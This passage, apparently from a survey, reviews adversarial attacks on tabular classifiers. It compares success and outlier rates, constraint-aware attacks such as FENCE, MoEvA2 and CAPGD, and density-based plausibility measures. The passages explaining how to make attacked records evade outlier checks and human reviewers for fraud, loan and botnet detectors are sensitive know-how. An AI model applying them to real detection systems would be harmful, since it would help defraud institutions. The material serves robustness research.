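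An appendix to the journal version gives different figures, such as 64 to 100 percent for FGSM, BIM and PGD on Electricity. The two sets of figures seem to come from different budgets. He and colleagues found the best budget for each combination of attack, classifier and data set, then chose the most common value, 0.3, as a standard for these three attacks. They say they based their analysis of imperceptibility on the standard budget, but the figures in the text fit the individually chosen budgets better. On house_16H, a housing data set, the best budget against the plain neural network was 0.1. The text reports a Euclidean length of roughly 0.3 for these attacks, whereas the appendix, which uses a budget of 0.3, reports 1.01 for FGSM.

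The appendix is more useful for judging the attacks because it lists each outlier rate beside the success rate. The ranges below cover the four classifiers.

| Data set | Attack | Success | Outliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | FGSM | 30–100% | 73–100% |
| | Carlini–Wagner | 20–31% | 14–16% |
| | DeepFool | 41–98% | 20–57% |
| | Random noise | 20–22% | 20–23% |
| Electricity | FGSM | 99–100% | 64–100% |
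| | Carlini–Wagner | 98–100% | 2–10% |
| | DeepFool | 99–100% | 12–39% |
| | Random noise | 41–48% | 93–94% |
| Higgs | FGSM | 87–100% | 100% |
| | Carlini–Wagner | 100% | 22–25% |
| | DeepFool | 100% | 12–15% |
| | Random noise | 48–50% | 100% |
| jm1 | FGSM | 92–100% | 100% |
| | Carlini–Wagner | 19–73% | 16–78% |
| | DeepFool | 34–100% | 52–83% |
| | Random noise | 19–66% | 100% |

Carlini–Wagner's low outlier rate on Adult is unimpressive, since the attack fooled the classifiers barely more often than random noise did. It did much better on Electricity, where it nearly always succeeded and produced at most 10 percent outliers. An attack can therefore succeed without pushing many records past the cut-off, at least on some data sets.

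The noise baseline also helps explain FGSM's results. On Higgs, random noise with a Euclidean length of 0.82 turns every record into an outlier, and FGSM unsurprisingly does the same with a length of about 1.3. FGSM's perturbations were also longer than necessary, since its best budget on Higgs was 0.07 for all four classifiers, less than a quarter of the standard 0.3. A fairer comparison would give each attack the smallest budget that reaches a set success rate and then count outliers.

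The results on jm1, a data set for predicting software defects, show how a covariance matrix can reveal drift that Euclidean length misses. Against TabTransformer, Carlini–Wagner's perturbations had an average Euclidean length of only 0.05, yet 78 percent of the attacked records were outliers. Many of jm1's features measure the size and complexity of the same program, so they are strongly correlated, and a tiny change to one alone can produce a combination that real programs don't have. Breast Cancer's features are also strongly correlated, because they include the radius, perimeter and area of cell nuclei. He and colleagues attribute its high outlier rates to a tightly clustered distribution, but near-duplicate features would have the same effect.

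TabAttackBench then combines Euclidean length, the share of features changed, the outlier rate and sensitivity into one imperceptibility score, which hides much of this information. Lower values are better for all four, and the score is their harmonic mean, which is pulled towards the smallest values, so one or two very good results can outweigh a bad one. In the jm1 example, Carlini–Wagner changed almost every feature and made 78 percent of records outliers, yet its score by the printed formula is about 0.07, well under the benchmark's limit of 0.181 for "imperceptible". The benchmark's preference for DeepFool is based partly on this score, so it is weak evidence that DeepFool keeps records close to the data.

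### What the outlier test should compare

The outlier test in the TabAttackBench preprint measures an attacked record's distance from the original record but compares it with a cut-off meant for distances from the mean. With 20 Gaussian features, about 73 percent of pairs of clean records would be farther apart than the 5 percent cut-off. In the journal version, He and colleagues define an outlier by its distance from the mean, but their formula for the outlier rate still uses the distance from the original record.

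The published numbers suggest the code doesn't follow the formula. The average length of Carlini–Wagner's perturbations rounds to 0.0000 on Adult with the plain neural network and on jm1 with logistic regression. If the test measured the distance from the original record, almost none of these records should be outliers, but the reported outlier rates are 16.0 and 15.5 percent. The code therefore probably measured the distance from the mean, as it should, and these rates are roughly what the test gives for unaltered records.

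If so, a reader has to subtract that baseline before judging an attack. Carlini–Wagner's outlier rate of 14 to 16 percent on Adult would mean that it created almost no new outliers, while DeepFool's 20 to 57 percent would mean an increase of 4 to 41 percentage points. The baseline also differs between data sets. On Electricity it can't be much above 2 percent, because Carlini–Wagner's rate against FT-Transformer was 1.7 percent.

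A chi-squared cut-off can flag far more than 5 percent of clean records when the data aren't Gaussian. Rare categories are one reason. A record in a category that makes up a share p of the data has a squared distance of at least 1/p − 1 from the mean, whatever its other values are. Adult has 105 columns after one-hot encoding, which gives a 5 percent cut-off of about 130, so anyone in a category shared by fewer than 1 in 131 people counts as an outlier. Long-tailed features, such as program size in jm1, can have a similar effect.

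The success rates in the same rows are misleading because they count records that the classifier already got wrong. On jm1 with logistic regression, Carlini–Wagner has a success rate of 19.25 percent but changes practically nothing. The classifier's accuracy on unaltered records was 80.75 percent, so it had misclassified the other 19.25 percent before any attack. Random noise has exactly the same success rate.

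A sounder test would use clean records to set the cut-off:

1. Compute the mean and covariance matrix from the training records.
2. Measure the distance from the mean for clean records that played no part in step 1, and set the cut-off at, say, their 95th percentile.
3. Attack only records that the classifier gets right, and keep the attacks that change its answer.
4. Count how many of these records were inside the cut-off before the attack and outside it afterwards.

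The second step keeps the false-alarm rate at about 5 percent whatever the shape of the data, without relying on a chi-squared distribution. The last step separates the effect of the attack from how unusual the original record already was. If a bank customer with a rare occupation was an outlier before the attack, that shouldn't be attributed to the attack.

The percentage of new outliers doesn't measure how far records move within the cut-off. Suppose an attack moves every record from the 50th to the 94th percentile of distance. It creates no outliers, but the records' distances as a group would differ greatly from those in real data. Comparing the whole distribution of distances before and after the attack would reveal this shift, but not a record in a gap between two clusters, where the distance from the mean can be small.

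The distance from the original record is also worth reporting, because it measures how much the attack changed. The natural comparison is with the distances between real records. With 20 Gaussian features, for example, the squared distance between two random records exceeds 62.8 in 5 percent of cases, which is twice the corresponding cut-off for squared distances from the mean. An attack that moves a record farther than that has changed it more than replacing it with a random real record usually would. But a shorter distance doesn't make the record plausible, so this comparison can't replace the test against the mean.

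### Distances and human reviewers

These measurements approximate a judgement that a person might make about the record. Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024), in *Constrained Adaptive Attack*, point out that imperceptibility matters in critical systems where human operators can stop an attack with a manual check. They list several proposed measures, including the one behind LowProFool, and note that researchers had neither tested them against human assessments nor compared them with each other. For their own attacks, they instead use the L2 norm, calling it the most established choice.

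The 2024 study by He and colleagues doesn't fill this gap. They examined attacked records themselves, using common knowledge and published medical ranges, and did not ask loan officers or doctors to pick out the altered ones. In their opening example, they place a patient's record beside its attacked version and correctly observe that a person can easily see the difference. But a reviewer usually sees only the submitted record and has to judge whether it looks odd by itself. The distance between the two versions matters only to someone who can compare them, such as a bank employee with last year's application on file.

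A record's Mahalanobis distance from the mean may match human judgement poorly. A reviewer may notice a body mass index of 67 at once but miss a small mismatch between two measures of program complexity, even though the mismatch can have the larger Mahalanobis distance. Reviewers also know things that a covariance matrix doesn't contain, such as which values an applicant has a motive to change.

In an experiment, reviewers could see clean and attacked records one at a time, in random order, and mark those they would send back for checking. The researchers could then test whether the Mahalanobis distance predicts these marks better than the L2 norm or the number of changed features does. The clean records would need to include unusual ones, because a reviewer who rejects every rare customer would catch many attacks without being able to tell attacked records from genuine ones.

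## Rules between features that a distance cannot express

Some attacked records contradict themselves, such as one that gives an age of 44 and an age band of "over 45". A single line of code can catch this without a human reviewer. A Mahalanobis limit doesn't exclude such records, and a contradictory record can be a smaller distance from the original than a consistent one.

Suppose ages are normally distributed with a mean of 45 and a standard deviation of 12 years, and a second column is 1 for people over 45 and 0 for everyone else. The two columns have a correlation of 0.8. An attacker lowers one person's age from 46 to 44.

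| Change | Mahalanobis length | Valid? |
|---|---|---|
| Age falls by 2 years, band stays "over 45" | 0.28 | No |
| Age falls by 2 years, band switches | 3.12 | Yes |

A budget of 1 allows the contradiction but excludes the consistent record. A budget of 3.12 allows both, but it also lets the age fall by 22 years with the band unchanged, so a 24-year-old could still be labelled "over 45". The covariance matrix holds only the average linear relation between the columns. Under that relation, a two-year fall in age should lower the band column by about 0.07, but the column actually jumps from 1 to 0 at a single age.

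Other rules fail for related reasons:

- **Whole numbers.** A budget that allows a change δ also allows half of it. If a borrower can go from two dependants to three, 2.5 dependants are within the budget too.
- **Order.** The changes δ and −δ have the same length. If a child died three days after birth, moving the date of death five days later gives a valid record, and moving it five days earlier puts death before birth.
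- **Products and ratios.** Simonetto, Dyrmishi and colleagues (2021), in *A Unified Framework for Adversarial Attack and Defense in Constrained Feature Space*, give the example of a credit total that must equal the monthly payment times the number of months. Extending a loan from 24 to 36 months should cut the payment by 42 marks if the total is 3,000, and by 167 marks if it is 12,000. But a given δ has the same Mahalanobis length for every record, so no budget can accept the 42-mark cut for the small loan and reject it for the large one.

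Rules about sums are a partial exception. If four fractions sum to 1 in every record, the data have no variance in the direction that changes the sum, so the strongest Mahalanobis step, δ*, preserves the total. Other attacks may not, especially if the distance uses a pseudo-inverse, which counts changes in that direction as zero distance.

### The COMPAS record

The COMPAS record from He and colleagues, described earlier, breaks this kind of rule. DeepFool changed the man's age from 80 to 18 but left his age band at "Greater than 45". It also changed his prior offences from 0 to 38 and his stay from 0 to 799 days.

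This attack used DeepFool, which searches for a small change in L2 distance with no Mahalanobis limit, so the record doesn't show what such a limit would allow. A tight limit would have blocked the attack, because if ages have a standard deviation of 12 years, the change in age alone makes the Mahalanobis distance at least 5.2. But the same limit would allow the step from 46 to 44.

### Updating dependent features together

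An attack can also enforce the rules directly. *FENCE* (Chernikova and Oprea, 2019) groups features that must change together into families, each with one representative feature. In the paper's classifier of malicious web domains, one family contains the number of connections to a domain, which is the representative, and the average number per computer. Each round of the attack has three steps.

1. Among the features that the attacker can change, find the one with the largest gradient.
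2. If it belongs to a family, change the representative and recompute the other members from it. Otherwise, change the feature alone.
3. If the record is now too far from the original in L2, reduce the change until it fits.

For comparison, Chernikova and Oprea ran the ordinary Carlini–Wagner attack, which fooled the classifier 98 percent of the time at an L2 distance of 20. Its records broke the rules. In one of them, a single computer made 233.56 connections, yet the average per computer was 59.94. (The paper's corrected version makes the average 233.56 as well, which still isn't a whole number of connections.)

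Recomputing the dependent features after the Carlini–Wagner attack finished left only 2 successes in 412, or about 0.5 percent. FENCE recomputed them during the search and succeeded 98.3 percent of the time at the same distance. Carlini–Wagner's success therefore depended almost entirely on feature combinations that real traffic can't produce, but the classifier was just as vulnerable to combinations that obey the rules.

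### A language for rules

FENCE needs its families and representatives defined anew for each application. Simonetto and colleagues instead let the user write rules as formulas. A formula can contain constants, features, the features' original values and the four arithmetic operations. It can compare two expressions or require a feature to take a value from a list. The user can join formulas with "and" and "or". Software turns each formula into a penalty, which is zero if the record obeys the rule.

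| Rule | Penalty |
|---|---|
| a ≤ b | max(0, a − b) |
| a = b | \|a − b\| |
| a is in a list | distance from a to the nearest value in the list |
| Rule 1 and rule 2 | sum of the two penalties |
| Rule 1 or rule 2 | smaller of the two penalties |

The age-band rule becomes "(age > 45 and band = 1) or (age ≤ 45 and band = 0)". Suppose the age column is rescaled so that 80 years count as 1. The contradictory record has an age of 44 and a band of 1, so the first bracket has a penalty of about 1/80 = 0.0125 and the second a penalty of 1. The rule's penalty is the smaller of the two, 0.0125. Any positive penalty makes the record invalid, and gradient descent on this penalty moves the age back above 45.

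Simonetto and colleagues built two attacks on these penalties. C-PGD is ordinary PGD with the penalties subtracted from the loss, plus a repair step for rules that have no usable gradient. MoEvA2 is a genetic algorithm that starts with copies of the valid original record and repeatedly mixes and mutates them. It keeps the versions that best combine fooling the classifier, staying close to the original in L2 distance, and obeying the rules.

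The table gives the results on two neural networks, as percentages of the original records. One network predicts whether Lending Club borrowers will repay, and the other detects botnet traffic in the CTU-13 data set. "Solver" means that a mathematical solver looked for a valid record near the one PGD produced.

| Data | Attack | Valid | Fools classifier | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lending Club | PGD | 0 | 22.2 | 0 |
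| | PGD, then solver | 2.4 | 0 | 0 |
| | C-PGD | 61.7 | 22.0 | 9.9 |
| | MoEvA2 | 100 | 99.9 | 97.5 |
| CTU-13 | PGD | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| | PGD, then solver | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| | C-PGD | 0 | 17.6 | 0 |
| | MoEvA2 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

On CTU-13, the classifier looks defenceless against PGD if invalid records count as successes, and completely safe if they don't. MoEvA2 fools it every time with valid records. C-PGD fails on this dataset, but that is weak evidence that the classifier is robust, since the data have 360 rules between features and Simonetto and colleagues think the gradients of so many penalties conflict.

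MoEvA2 doesn't need gradients, so it also works on random forests, which combine many decision trees. It succeeded on 5 to 42 percent of records across four data sets. An attack that ignored the rules produced valid successes on none of the records in three of those data sets and on 8.5 percent in the fourth, a set of phishing web addresses.

### Stronger gradient attacks

C-PGD had weaknesses besides conflicting gradients. In *Constrained Adaptive Attack*, Simonetto and colleagues replace it with CAPGD, which halves its step size when progress stalls and starts from both the original record and a random one nearby. After every step, CAPGD recomputes any feature that a rule defines by a formula, such as a loan's instalment. The full attack, CAA, runs CAPGD first, then the slower MoEvA2 on the records where CAPGD failed.

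The table shows the accuracy of TabNet, a neural network for tabular data, on the records that the attacks tried to change. If an attack produces an invalid record, it counts as a correct answer by TabNet, so low accuracy means that many attacks succeeded with valid records.

| Data | No attack | C-PGD | CAPGD | CAA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing addresses | 93.4% | 88.5% | 19.3% | 11.0% |
| Lending Club | 67.4% | 67.4% | 6.3% | 0.4% |
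| CTU-13 | 96.1% | 96.1% | 96.1% | 0.0% |
| Intensive-care survival | 79.7% | 76.0% | 10.2% | 5.3% |

Anyone who tested TabNet only with C-PGD would have concluded that the rules protected it. Some other networks held up better, and two of the five stayed at 95.3 percent on CTU-13 even under CAA.

LowProFool, which enforces no rules between features, produced valid, successful attacks for only 3 original records across all these tests. C-PGD did so for 132. CAPGD succeeded on all of those records and on 6,597 others.

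Recomputing features after every step made a clear difference only on the loan data, where TabNet's accuracy was 6.3 percent with it and 30.4 percent without it. Accuracy hardly changed on the phishing and intensive-care data. This is probably because the loan data contain exact non-linear formulas, which a small step almost always breaks.

This also casts doubt on a defence in the 2021 paper by Simonetto and colleagues. They added columns that each showed whether exactly one of two features was at or above its mean, and required attacked records to keep these columns correct. MoEvA2's success rate fell from 97.5 to 80.4 percent on Lending Club and from 100 percent to zero on CTU-13. But a bank would compute such columns itself, and an attack that recomputed them after each change would obey the new rules. Part of the drop may therefore be due to how MoEvA2 searches rather than to a safer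 classifier.

### Raising the penalty on broken rules

C-PGD gives every rule the same fixed weight. Nishad, Mukhoty and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Adversarial Perturbation*, increase the weight of rules that stay broken. They look for the smallest L2 change that fools the classifier and satisfies every rule, with each rule written as gⱼ(x + δ) ≤ bⱼ. If an attacked record exceeds the limit bⱼ by an amount vⱼ, the attack's objective grows by

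λⱼvⱼ + ½ρⱼvⱼ²

where λⱼ and ρⱼ are weights for that rule. This is the augmented Lagrangian method, a standard technique for optimisation under constraints.

1. Move δ a small step down the gradient of the whole objective.
2. Increase λⱼ by ρⱼvⱼ for every broken rule.
3. At intervals, multiply ρⱼ by a constant for every rule that is still broken, up to a maximum.

The requirement to fool the classifier has its own pair of weights and works the same way.

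With an L2 limit of 0.4, this attack succeeded on 45.2 percent of Lending Club records, compared with 19.4 percent for MoEvA2 and none for PGD. When Nishad and colleagues gave both attacks more rounds and MoEvA2 a larger population, MoEvA2 succeeded on 69.4 percent and this attack on 56.6 percent, though each MoEvA2 round took about six times as long. On the other four data sets, which cover network traffic and water systems, the same changes brought the two attacks' success rates within about one percentage point of each other.

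Nishad and colleagues also look for a single perturbation that works on many records. Such a perturbation succeeded on 75.4 percent of unseen records of medical-device traffic but only 2.9 percent of loans. The instalment formula is a likely cause of the low rate on loans, because the change in the instalment that satisfies the formula depends on the size of the loan.

The method requires rules with a gradient. That suits formulas and limits, but not whole numbers or one-hot categories.

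### Learning the rules from data

Experts who write these rules by hand may not know them all. In *On the Robustness of Domain Constraints*, Sheatsley, Hoak and colleagues (2021) learn the rules from records instead. Their method starts with every possible rule of a simple form and deletes each one that any real record breaks. If no record of network traffic combines the service SSH with the protocol UDP, the method keeps a rule against that combination.

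On data about network intrusions and phishing sites, up to 82 percent of the records that PGD produced broke a learned rule. Repairing them raised the classifiers' accuracy under attack by up to 34 percent. Part of that gain comes from the scoring, which counted records that could not be repaired as correctly classified. On the phishing data, about 40 percent of PGD's records could not be repaired. Sheatsley and colleagues' own attack changes one feature at a time, and the repair worked on nearly all of its records.

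A combination that never occurs in the training data may still be possible. Rules learned from training records alone rejected 1.7 percent of the real test records for network traffic and 0.45 percent of those for phishing sites. The method also sorts continuous features into bins, so it can't learn an exact formula for an instalment. Its running time grows exponentially with the number of features, so Sheatsley and colleagues cut the network data from 41 features to 11, which lowered their models' accuracy from 77 to 70 percent.

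Nishad and colleagues learn linear rules from the directions in which normal records don't vary, the same directions that a pseudo-inverse ignores. They find a vector c for which xᵀc is close to zero in normal records, then require the attacked record's value to stay below the normal average plus one standard deviation. This puts those directions to better use than discarding them, but the rule is loose in some ways and strict in others:

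- It has no lower limit, so a large negative value passes.
- They suggest adding several such directions together to form c. Violations in two of the directions can then cancel out.
- If the values of xᵀc are roughly Gaussian, about 16 percent of normal records break the rule before any attack.

### What an attacker can change and afford

A record can be valid even if the attacker could not make the changes needed to produce it. When DeepFool attacked a neural network on the Adult census data, it changed race in 10 percent of the 6,513 records, sex in 5 percent and marital status in 17 percent, as He and colleagues report. The new values are legal categories, so they would pass any validity check. The usual fix is to freeze such features, as Simonetto and colleagues do with 324 of the 756 features in CTU-13.

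Some features can change in only one direction. A botnet operator can add connections, but removing them might stop the malicious activity. A Mahalanobis budget can't express this rule because it treats increases and decreases alike, but the constraint language of Simonetto and colleagues can, as "feature ≥ original value".

Other changes are possible but slow or expensive. In one record, FENCE raised the age of a domain's registration from 349 to 3,616. If the unit is days, the attacker would have to wait almost nine years or buy an old domain. Chernikova and Oprea suggest freezing the feature if changing it would be prohibitively slow or expensive, but that rules out a change the attacker could still make.

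Kireev and colleagues compare the cost of an attack with its gain. Their method, according to He and colleagues, searches a graph for changes that satisfy limits on both. Suppose an attack needs two false details, and each costs a fraudster 60 euros. The attack is then profitable for a purchase of 500 euros but not for one of 100. A single budget ε for all records can't reflect this difference. A feature's spread is also a poor guide to the cost of faking it. Domain ages vary widely, so a large change adds little to the Mahalanobis distance, but age is one of the hardest things to fake.

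Even a record that passes all these tests may not correspond to any working program or real transaction. Problem-space attacks avoid this by changing the object itself. For example, Pierazzi and colleagues transplant code from harmless Android apps into malicious ones. Simonetto and colleagues point out that such attacks need transformations designed for each domain and more computation than changing feature values.

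FENCE converts its changes back into raw data. In one case, the changes required only 12 extra network connections, which an attacker who controls both ends could make. This conversion isn't possible when a data set leaves out the original traffic. Sheatsley and colleagues instead keep each feature within the range seen for the record's class, so a flood of traffic keeps a high packet rate. This is a weak substitute because the attack can fail even when every feature is in range.

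### Valid records that are still improbable

A second COMPAS record from He and colleagues shows why rules can't replace a measure of plausibility. DeepFool turned an 83-year-old man with no prior offences into an 18-year-old with 38 and a stay of 799 days, and this time it changed his age band to "Less than 25". The age and the band agree, but an 18-year-old with 38 prior offences is hardly believable. Both COMPAS records ended at these same three values, probably because the attack pushed the features to the edges of their ranges. Rules about ranges accept a record with every feature at the edge of its range, although almost no real person has such a record.

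Simonetto and colleagues' tests of the Constrained Adaptive Attack also don't measure plausibility. Their L2 limit of 0.5 lets one feature move across half its range if the features run from 0 to 1, so some of the valid successes may be very unlikely records. FraudBench, the 2026 study by Zeng and colleagues, enforces rules and freezes fields but has no separate term for plausibility.

These attacks could easily include a limit on the record-to-centre distance as one of their rules, although it can't replace the others. The squared distance consists only of sums and products of features and constants, so it has the gradient that Constrained Adversarial Perturbation requires, and a limit on it can already be written in the language of Simonetto and colleagues. MoEvA2 could minimise the distance alongside its other goals.

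Rounding a count or recomputing an instalment to satisfy a rule may push a record back outside the distance limit, so the attack has to check both kinds of limit again at the end. Features that a rule determines also distort the distance, as the age band did, so it is better to compute the covariance matrix without them and fill them in afterwards. Without the band column, the valid change that lowers the age from 46 to 44 has a length of 0.17 instead of 3.12, which is within a budget of 1, and the band is then updated to match the new age.

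## Local density and learned models as alternatives to covariance

Other methods can measure plausibility more accurately than a covariance matrix when the data have clusters, curves or gaps. Some estimate how densely real records surround a point, and others train a neural network to learn the shape of the data. Many come from research on counterfactual explanations, where researchers, much like attackers, look for a realistic change that alters a decision.

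### Kernel density estimation

Kernel density estimation puts a small bump, called a kernel, on every stored record and adds the bumps together. The density at x is proportional to

(1/n) Σᵢ k((x − xᵢ)/h)

where x₁, …, xₙ are the stored records, k is the shape of the bump and h, the bandwidth, sets its width. Because each bump is local, the estimate can follow clusters of any shape. For the two clusters at −3 and +3 from the earlier example, a Gaussian kernel with a bandwidth of 0.3 makes the density in the middle of the gap about 3 × 10⁻¹¹ times the density at a cluster's centre. With a bandwidth of 3, though, the estimate is 7 percent higher in the gap than at the centres, which is the same mistake that the covariance matrix makes.

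Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2013), in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, added a density term to an attack on malware detectors. Their attack minimises

g(x') − (λ/n) Σᵢ k((x' − xᵢ)/h)

within a fixed distance of the original record. The score g is positive for files that the classifier calls malicious, and the sum runs over legitimate files only. The term wasn't meant to make the attack realistic. Gradient descent on g alone can wander into regions without data, where training hardly constrains the classifier and the attack may stall before it succeeds. The density term pulls the search towards legitimate files, where a low score is more dependable.

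The experiments used PDF files, with counts of about 100 keywords as features. The attacker could add keywords but not remove them, since removing an embedded object can corrupt the file. Without the density term, adding 5 to 10 keywords was almost always enough to fool a linear classifier. Including the term lowered the success rate against that classifier because it made the path less direct, but raised it against non-linear support vector machines and neural networks. The networks' score is nearly flat far from the decision boundary, so plain gradient descent often had no direction to follow, and much of the networks' apparent robustness came from this weakness in the attack.

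A higher estimated density doesn't guarantee a plausible result. When Biggio and colleagues altered an image of a handwritten 3 so that the classifier would label it a 7, the density term made the result look like a mixture of the two digits.

Kernel estimates also get worse as the number of features grows. With 100 uncorrelated, standardised Gaussian features, two random records are about 14 apart. If the bandwidth is 1, a typical stored record contributes only e⁻¹⁰⁰ of its peak height to the density at a genuine new record. A copy of a stored record, shifted by a distance of 1, receives 61 percent of the peak height from that record alone. The estimated density is therefore far higher at a slightly altered copy than at a genuine new record. A wider bandwidth reduces this problem but blurs the gaps between clusters. M-Attack's density test, used on tables with up to 140 features, may have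 the same problem.

A Gaussian mixture is a compromise that uses a few ellipsoids, called components, instead of one bump per record. *Probabilistically Plausible Counterfactual Explanations with Normalizing Flows* (Wielopolski, Furman and colleagues, 2024) describes a method by Artelt and Hammer that finds, for each component, the nearest record that changes the decision and lies within a Mahalanobis limit around that component's centre. The method then keeps the nearest of these records. Two components would handle the two-cluster example almost perfectly, but the researcher has to choose the number of components, and Gaussian components are hard to fit to many features. In Wielopolski and colleagues' tests, the method returned nothing on HELOC, a credit data set with 23 features.

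### The local outlier factor and DACE

The local outlier factor, or LOF, compares the density around a record with the density around its neighbours. For a record a and a chosen number of neighbours k:

1. Find the k stored records nearest to a.
2. For each neighbour b, take the distance from a to b or the distance from b to its own kth nearest neighbour, whichever is larger.
3. Average these distances. The local density of a is 1 divided by the average.
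4. Divide the average local density of the neighbours by the local density of a.

A result near 1 means that a is about as crowded as its neighbours, and a result well above 1 marks it as an outlier.

Because the local outlier factor (LOF) compares a record only with its neighbours, the same gap can be normal in one region and suspicious in another. Suppose small loans in a data set are 10 marks apart and large ones 1,000 marks apart, and let k = 1. A step of 1,000 marks beyond either group has the same Mahalanobis length, but it gives a record an LOF of 100 if it starts from the last small loan and 1 if it starts from the last large loan.

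Kanamori, Takagi and colleagues (2020), in *DACE*, combine LOF with the Mahalanobis distance to find counterfactual explanations. In outline, their method minimises

d(x, x') + λ · LOF(x')

over the changes that produce the desired decision, where d is the Mahalanobis distance and λ sets the trade-off. They argue that earlier methods suggested unrealistic changes because they neglected two things: correlations between features, which the Mahalanobis distance takes into account, and the risk of producing an outlier, which LOF measures.

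Both terms are necessary. In the two-cluster data, moving a record from −3 to 0 adds a Mahalanobis distance of only 1, but its LOF is high because it is now far from neighbours that are themselves close together. LOF doesn't depend on the original record. Another customer's genuine application usually has an LOF near 1 however different it is from the original, so only the distance term penalizes copying it.

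DACE uses mixed-integer linear optimisation, which can handle whole numbers and yes-or-no choices but needs linear formulas. Neither the Mahalanobis distance, which contains squares, nor LOF, which depends on which records are nearest, is linear. Kanamori's thesis, *Studies on Explainable Machine Learning Based on Integer Linear Optimization* (2022), describes a substitute objective that approximates the original with far fewer variables and constraints. The best record under the approximation may not be the best under the exact formula, so it is worth recomputing its exact LOF afterwards.

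### A learned embedding

Mathov and colleagues train a neural network f, called an embedding, to turn each record into a short list of continuous numbers. A single further layer classifies these lists, and the two parts together form a surrogate model that stands in for the real target. The attack minimises

L(x') + ‖f(x) − f(x')‖

where L is small when the surrogate gives a wrong answer. The second term is meant to keep the record consistent by keeping it close to the original in the embedding. Each round has three steps.

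1. Among the features that the attacker can change and the attack hasn't yet selected, select the one with the largest gradient.
2. Compute a step for all the features selected so far.
3. Move each selected value to the nearest one that its own feature allows.

They attacked 500 records from each of three data sets, then tried the results on three tree-based models.

| Data | Features | Average number changed | Success on surrogate | Success on tree-based models |
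|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home Credit loans | 52 | 2.3 | 98.2% | 36–38% |
| Intensive care | 126 | 3.5 | 94.4% | 20–27% |
| Airbnb prices | 157 | 5.3 | 99.8% | 14–21% |

Selecting features by their importance to the tree-based model instead of by the surrogate's gradient raised the rates in the last column to between 30 and 61 percent.

These figures measure wrong predictions and don't show whether the records are plausible. The third step checks each feature separately, so a record with a birth year of 1980 and a death year of 1970 would pass. Mathov and colleagues acknowledge that this step doesn't ensure that the combination of values is possible, and they leave evaluating whether correlations are preserved to future work. The implementation never estimates the probability in their consistency condition.

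The embedding is a weak substitute. The network is trained on triplets, each containing a record, another from the same class and one from a different class, to place the two from the same class closer together. It therefore learns what separates good borrowers from bad ones, which can differ from what makes an application probable. On the Home Credit data, it also reduces 52 features to 4 numbers. This leaves at least 48 independent directions around any record in which a tiny change barely affects the embedding, so the second term of the objective can't penalise such a change.

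The attack is also designed to change as few features as possible, which conflicts with preserving correlations. Mathov and colleagues made this conflict harder to notice during data preparation by dropping all but one of any group of features with correlations above 0.95 or below −0.95.

### Perturbing the compressed record

The 2025 attack by He and colleagues perturbs records in the compressed form that a variational autoencoder gives them. It adds a change Δz to a record's compressed code z and minimises

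λ · max(s_true − s_other, 0) + ‖Δz‖²

where s_true is the classifier's score for the true class of the decoded record and s_other is its highest score for any other class. Unlike an ellipsoid, the set of records that the decoder can produce may be curved, and one step in the code can change several related features together.

He and colleagues tested the attack on six data sets and three classifiers, and compared it with four others. Two of these, FGSM and PGD, change the original features. The third applies PGD to the code, and the fourth, DeltaZ, multiplies the entries of the code and works only when there are two classes. In the table, the first number in each cell is the percentage of records that fooled a plain neural network, and the second is the percentage that fooled it and passed an outlier test.

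| Data | PGD on features | PGD on code | DeltaZ | He and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 95.8 / 20.8 | 59.2 / 12.2 | 73.4 / 50.0 | 51.0 / 42.6 |
| Phishing | 96.8 / 0 | 93.0 / 21.0 | 82.6 / 79.6 | 98.0 / 80.6 |
| German Credit | 89.5 / 70.4 | 18.1 / 16.8 | 8.1 / 8.1 | 9.4 / 9.4 |
| Electricity | 62.6 / 62.6 | 73.2 / 66.4 | 65.8 / 64.6 | 80.2 / 77.8 |
| PenDigits | 85.4 / 85.0 | 66.0 / 61.8 | – | 90.8 / 85.8 |
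| Covertype | 95.0 / 0 | 85.1 / 45.7 | – | 88.7 / 56.7 |

The new attack does much better than PGD on phishing sites and forest cover (Covertype), but barely better on handwritten digits (PenDigits). Across all three classifiers, between 9.4 and 89.0 percent of the attack's records both fooled the classifier and passed the test.

The printed formula for the second number multiplies the success rate by the share of inliers. This is correct only if success and passing the test are independent, or if the share covers only successful attacks. The published figures fit the latter. On Adult, the attack fooled the network with 255 of 500 records, and the reported outlier rate of 16.5 percent matches 42 of those 255 but no whole number out of 500. The second number therefore seems to correctly measure the share of all attacked records that both fooled the network and passed the test.

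The autoencoder was poor on German Credit, where it had only 1,000 records to learn from, and reconstructed categories correctly 74 percent of the time. A record has 11 categorical features in this experiment, so about three of them change when it passes through the autoencoder, even if Δz is zero.

The method also makes feasibility hard to control, because no entry of the code corresponds to a single feature. On Adult, the attack changed 4.7 of 12 features on average. Adding a penalty on the total change to the record cut the success rate from 51 to 29 percent, but the attack still changed 4.6 features. An applicant who can edit only two fields on a form couldn't use most of these records.

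The plausibility judgment still depends on a covariance matrix, because the outlier test uses the Mahalanobis distance between the result's code and the mean code of the training records.

### Flows and other learned densities

A normalizing flow is a chain of reversible transformations that turns a simple Gaussian into a distribution resembling the data. Because every step is reversible, the model can compute an exact density for any record. Wielopolski and colleagues use this density to guide counterfactual explanations, minimising

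d(x, x') + λ[V(x') + max(t − p(x' | y'), 0)]

where V is positive until the classifier chooses the desired class y', and p is the flow's density for that class. The last term vanishes once the density reaches a threshold t, which they set at the median for training records.

A flow can represent curved and uneven distributions, but because it smoothly and reversibly transforms a single Gaussian, it can't produce completely separate clusters. Some density always remains between them, although a good fit makes it very small. Ordinary flows also assume continuous features, and all seven data sets in these experiments were purely numerical.

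Tan, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Density-Guided Robust Counterfactual Explanations on Tabular Data under Model Multiplicity*, learn the density by training a classifier on the real classes plus one extra class of uniformly random noise. With an ideal classifier, the score for the desired class minus the score for noise equals log p(x' | y') plus a constant. A second network then moves the record along a continuous path, with a penalty if the endpoint's density score is too low.

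They tested whether the results would change the decisions of seven classifiers. On Adult, an average of 90.1 percent did, compared with 75.2 percent for the best competing method. Without the density term, the average fell to 81.5 percent. When they trained the generator with very little noise, it took shortcuts through sparse regions and produced what they call adversarial examples instead of valid counterfactuals.

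This supports Biggio and colleagues' argument that a classifier's predictions are more reliable where data are plentiful. It also suggests that density guidance could help attacks transfer to other models. But if seven different classifiers assign a record to the new class, the simplest explanation may be that it belongs there, in which case the attack hasn't exposed a mistake.

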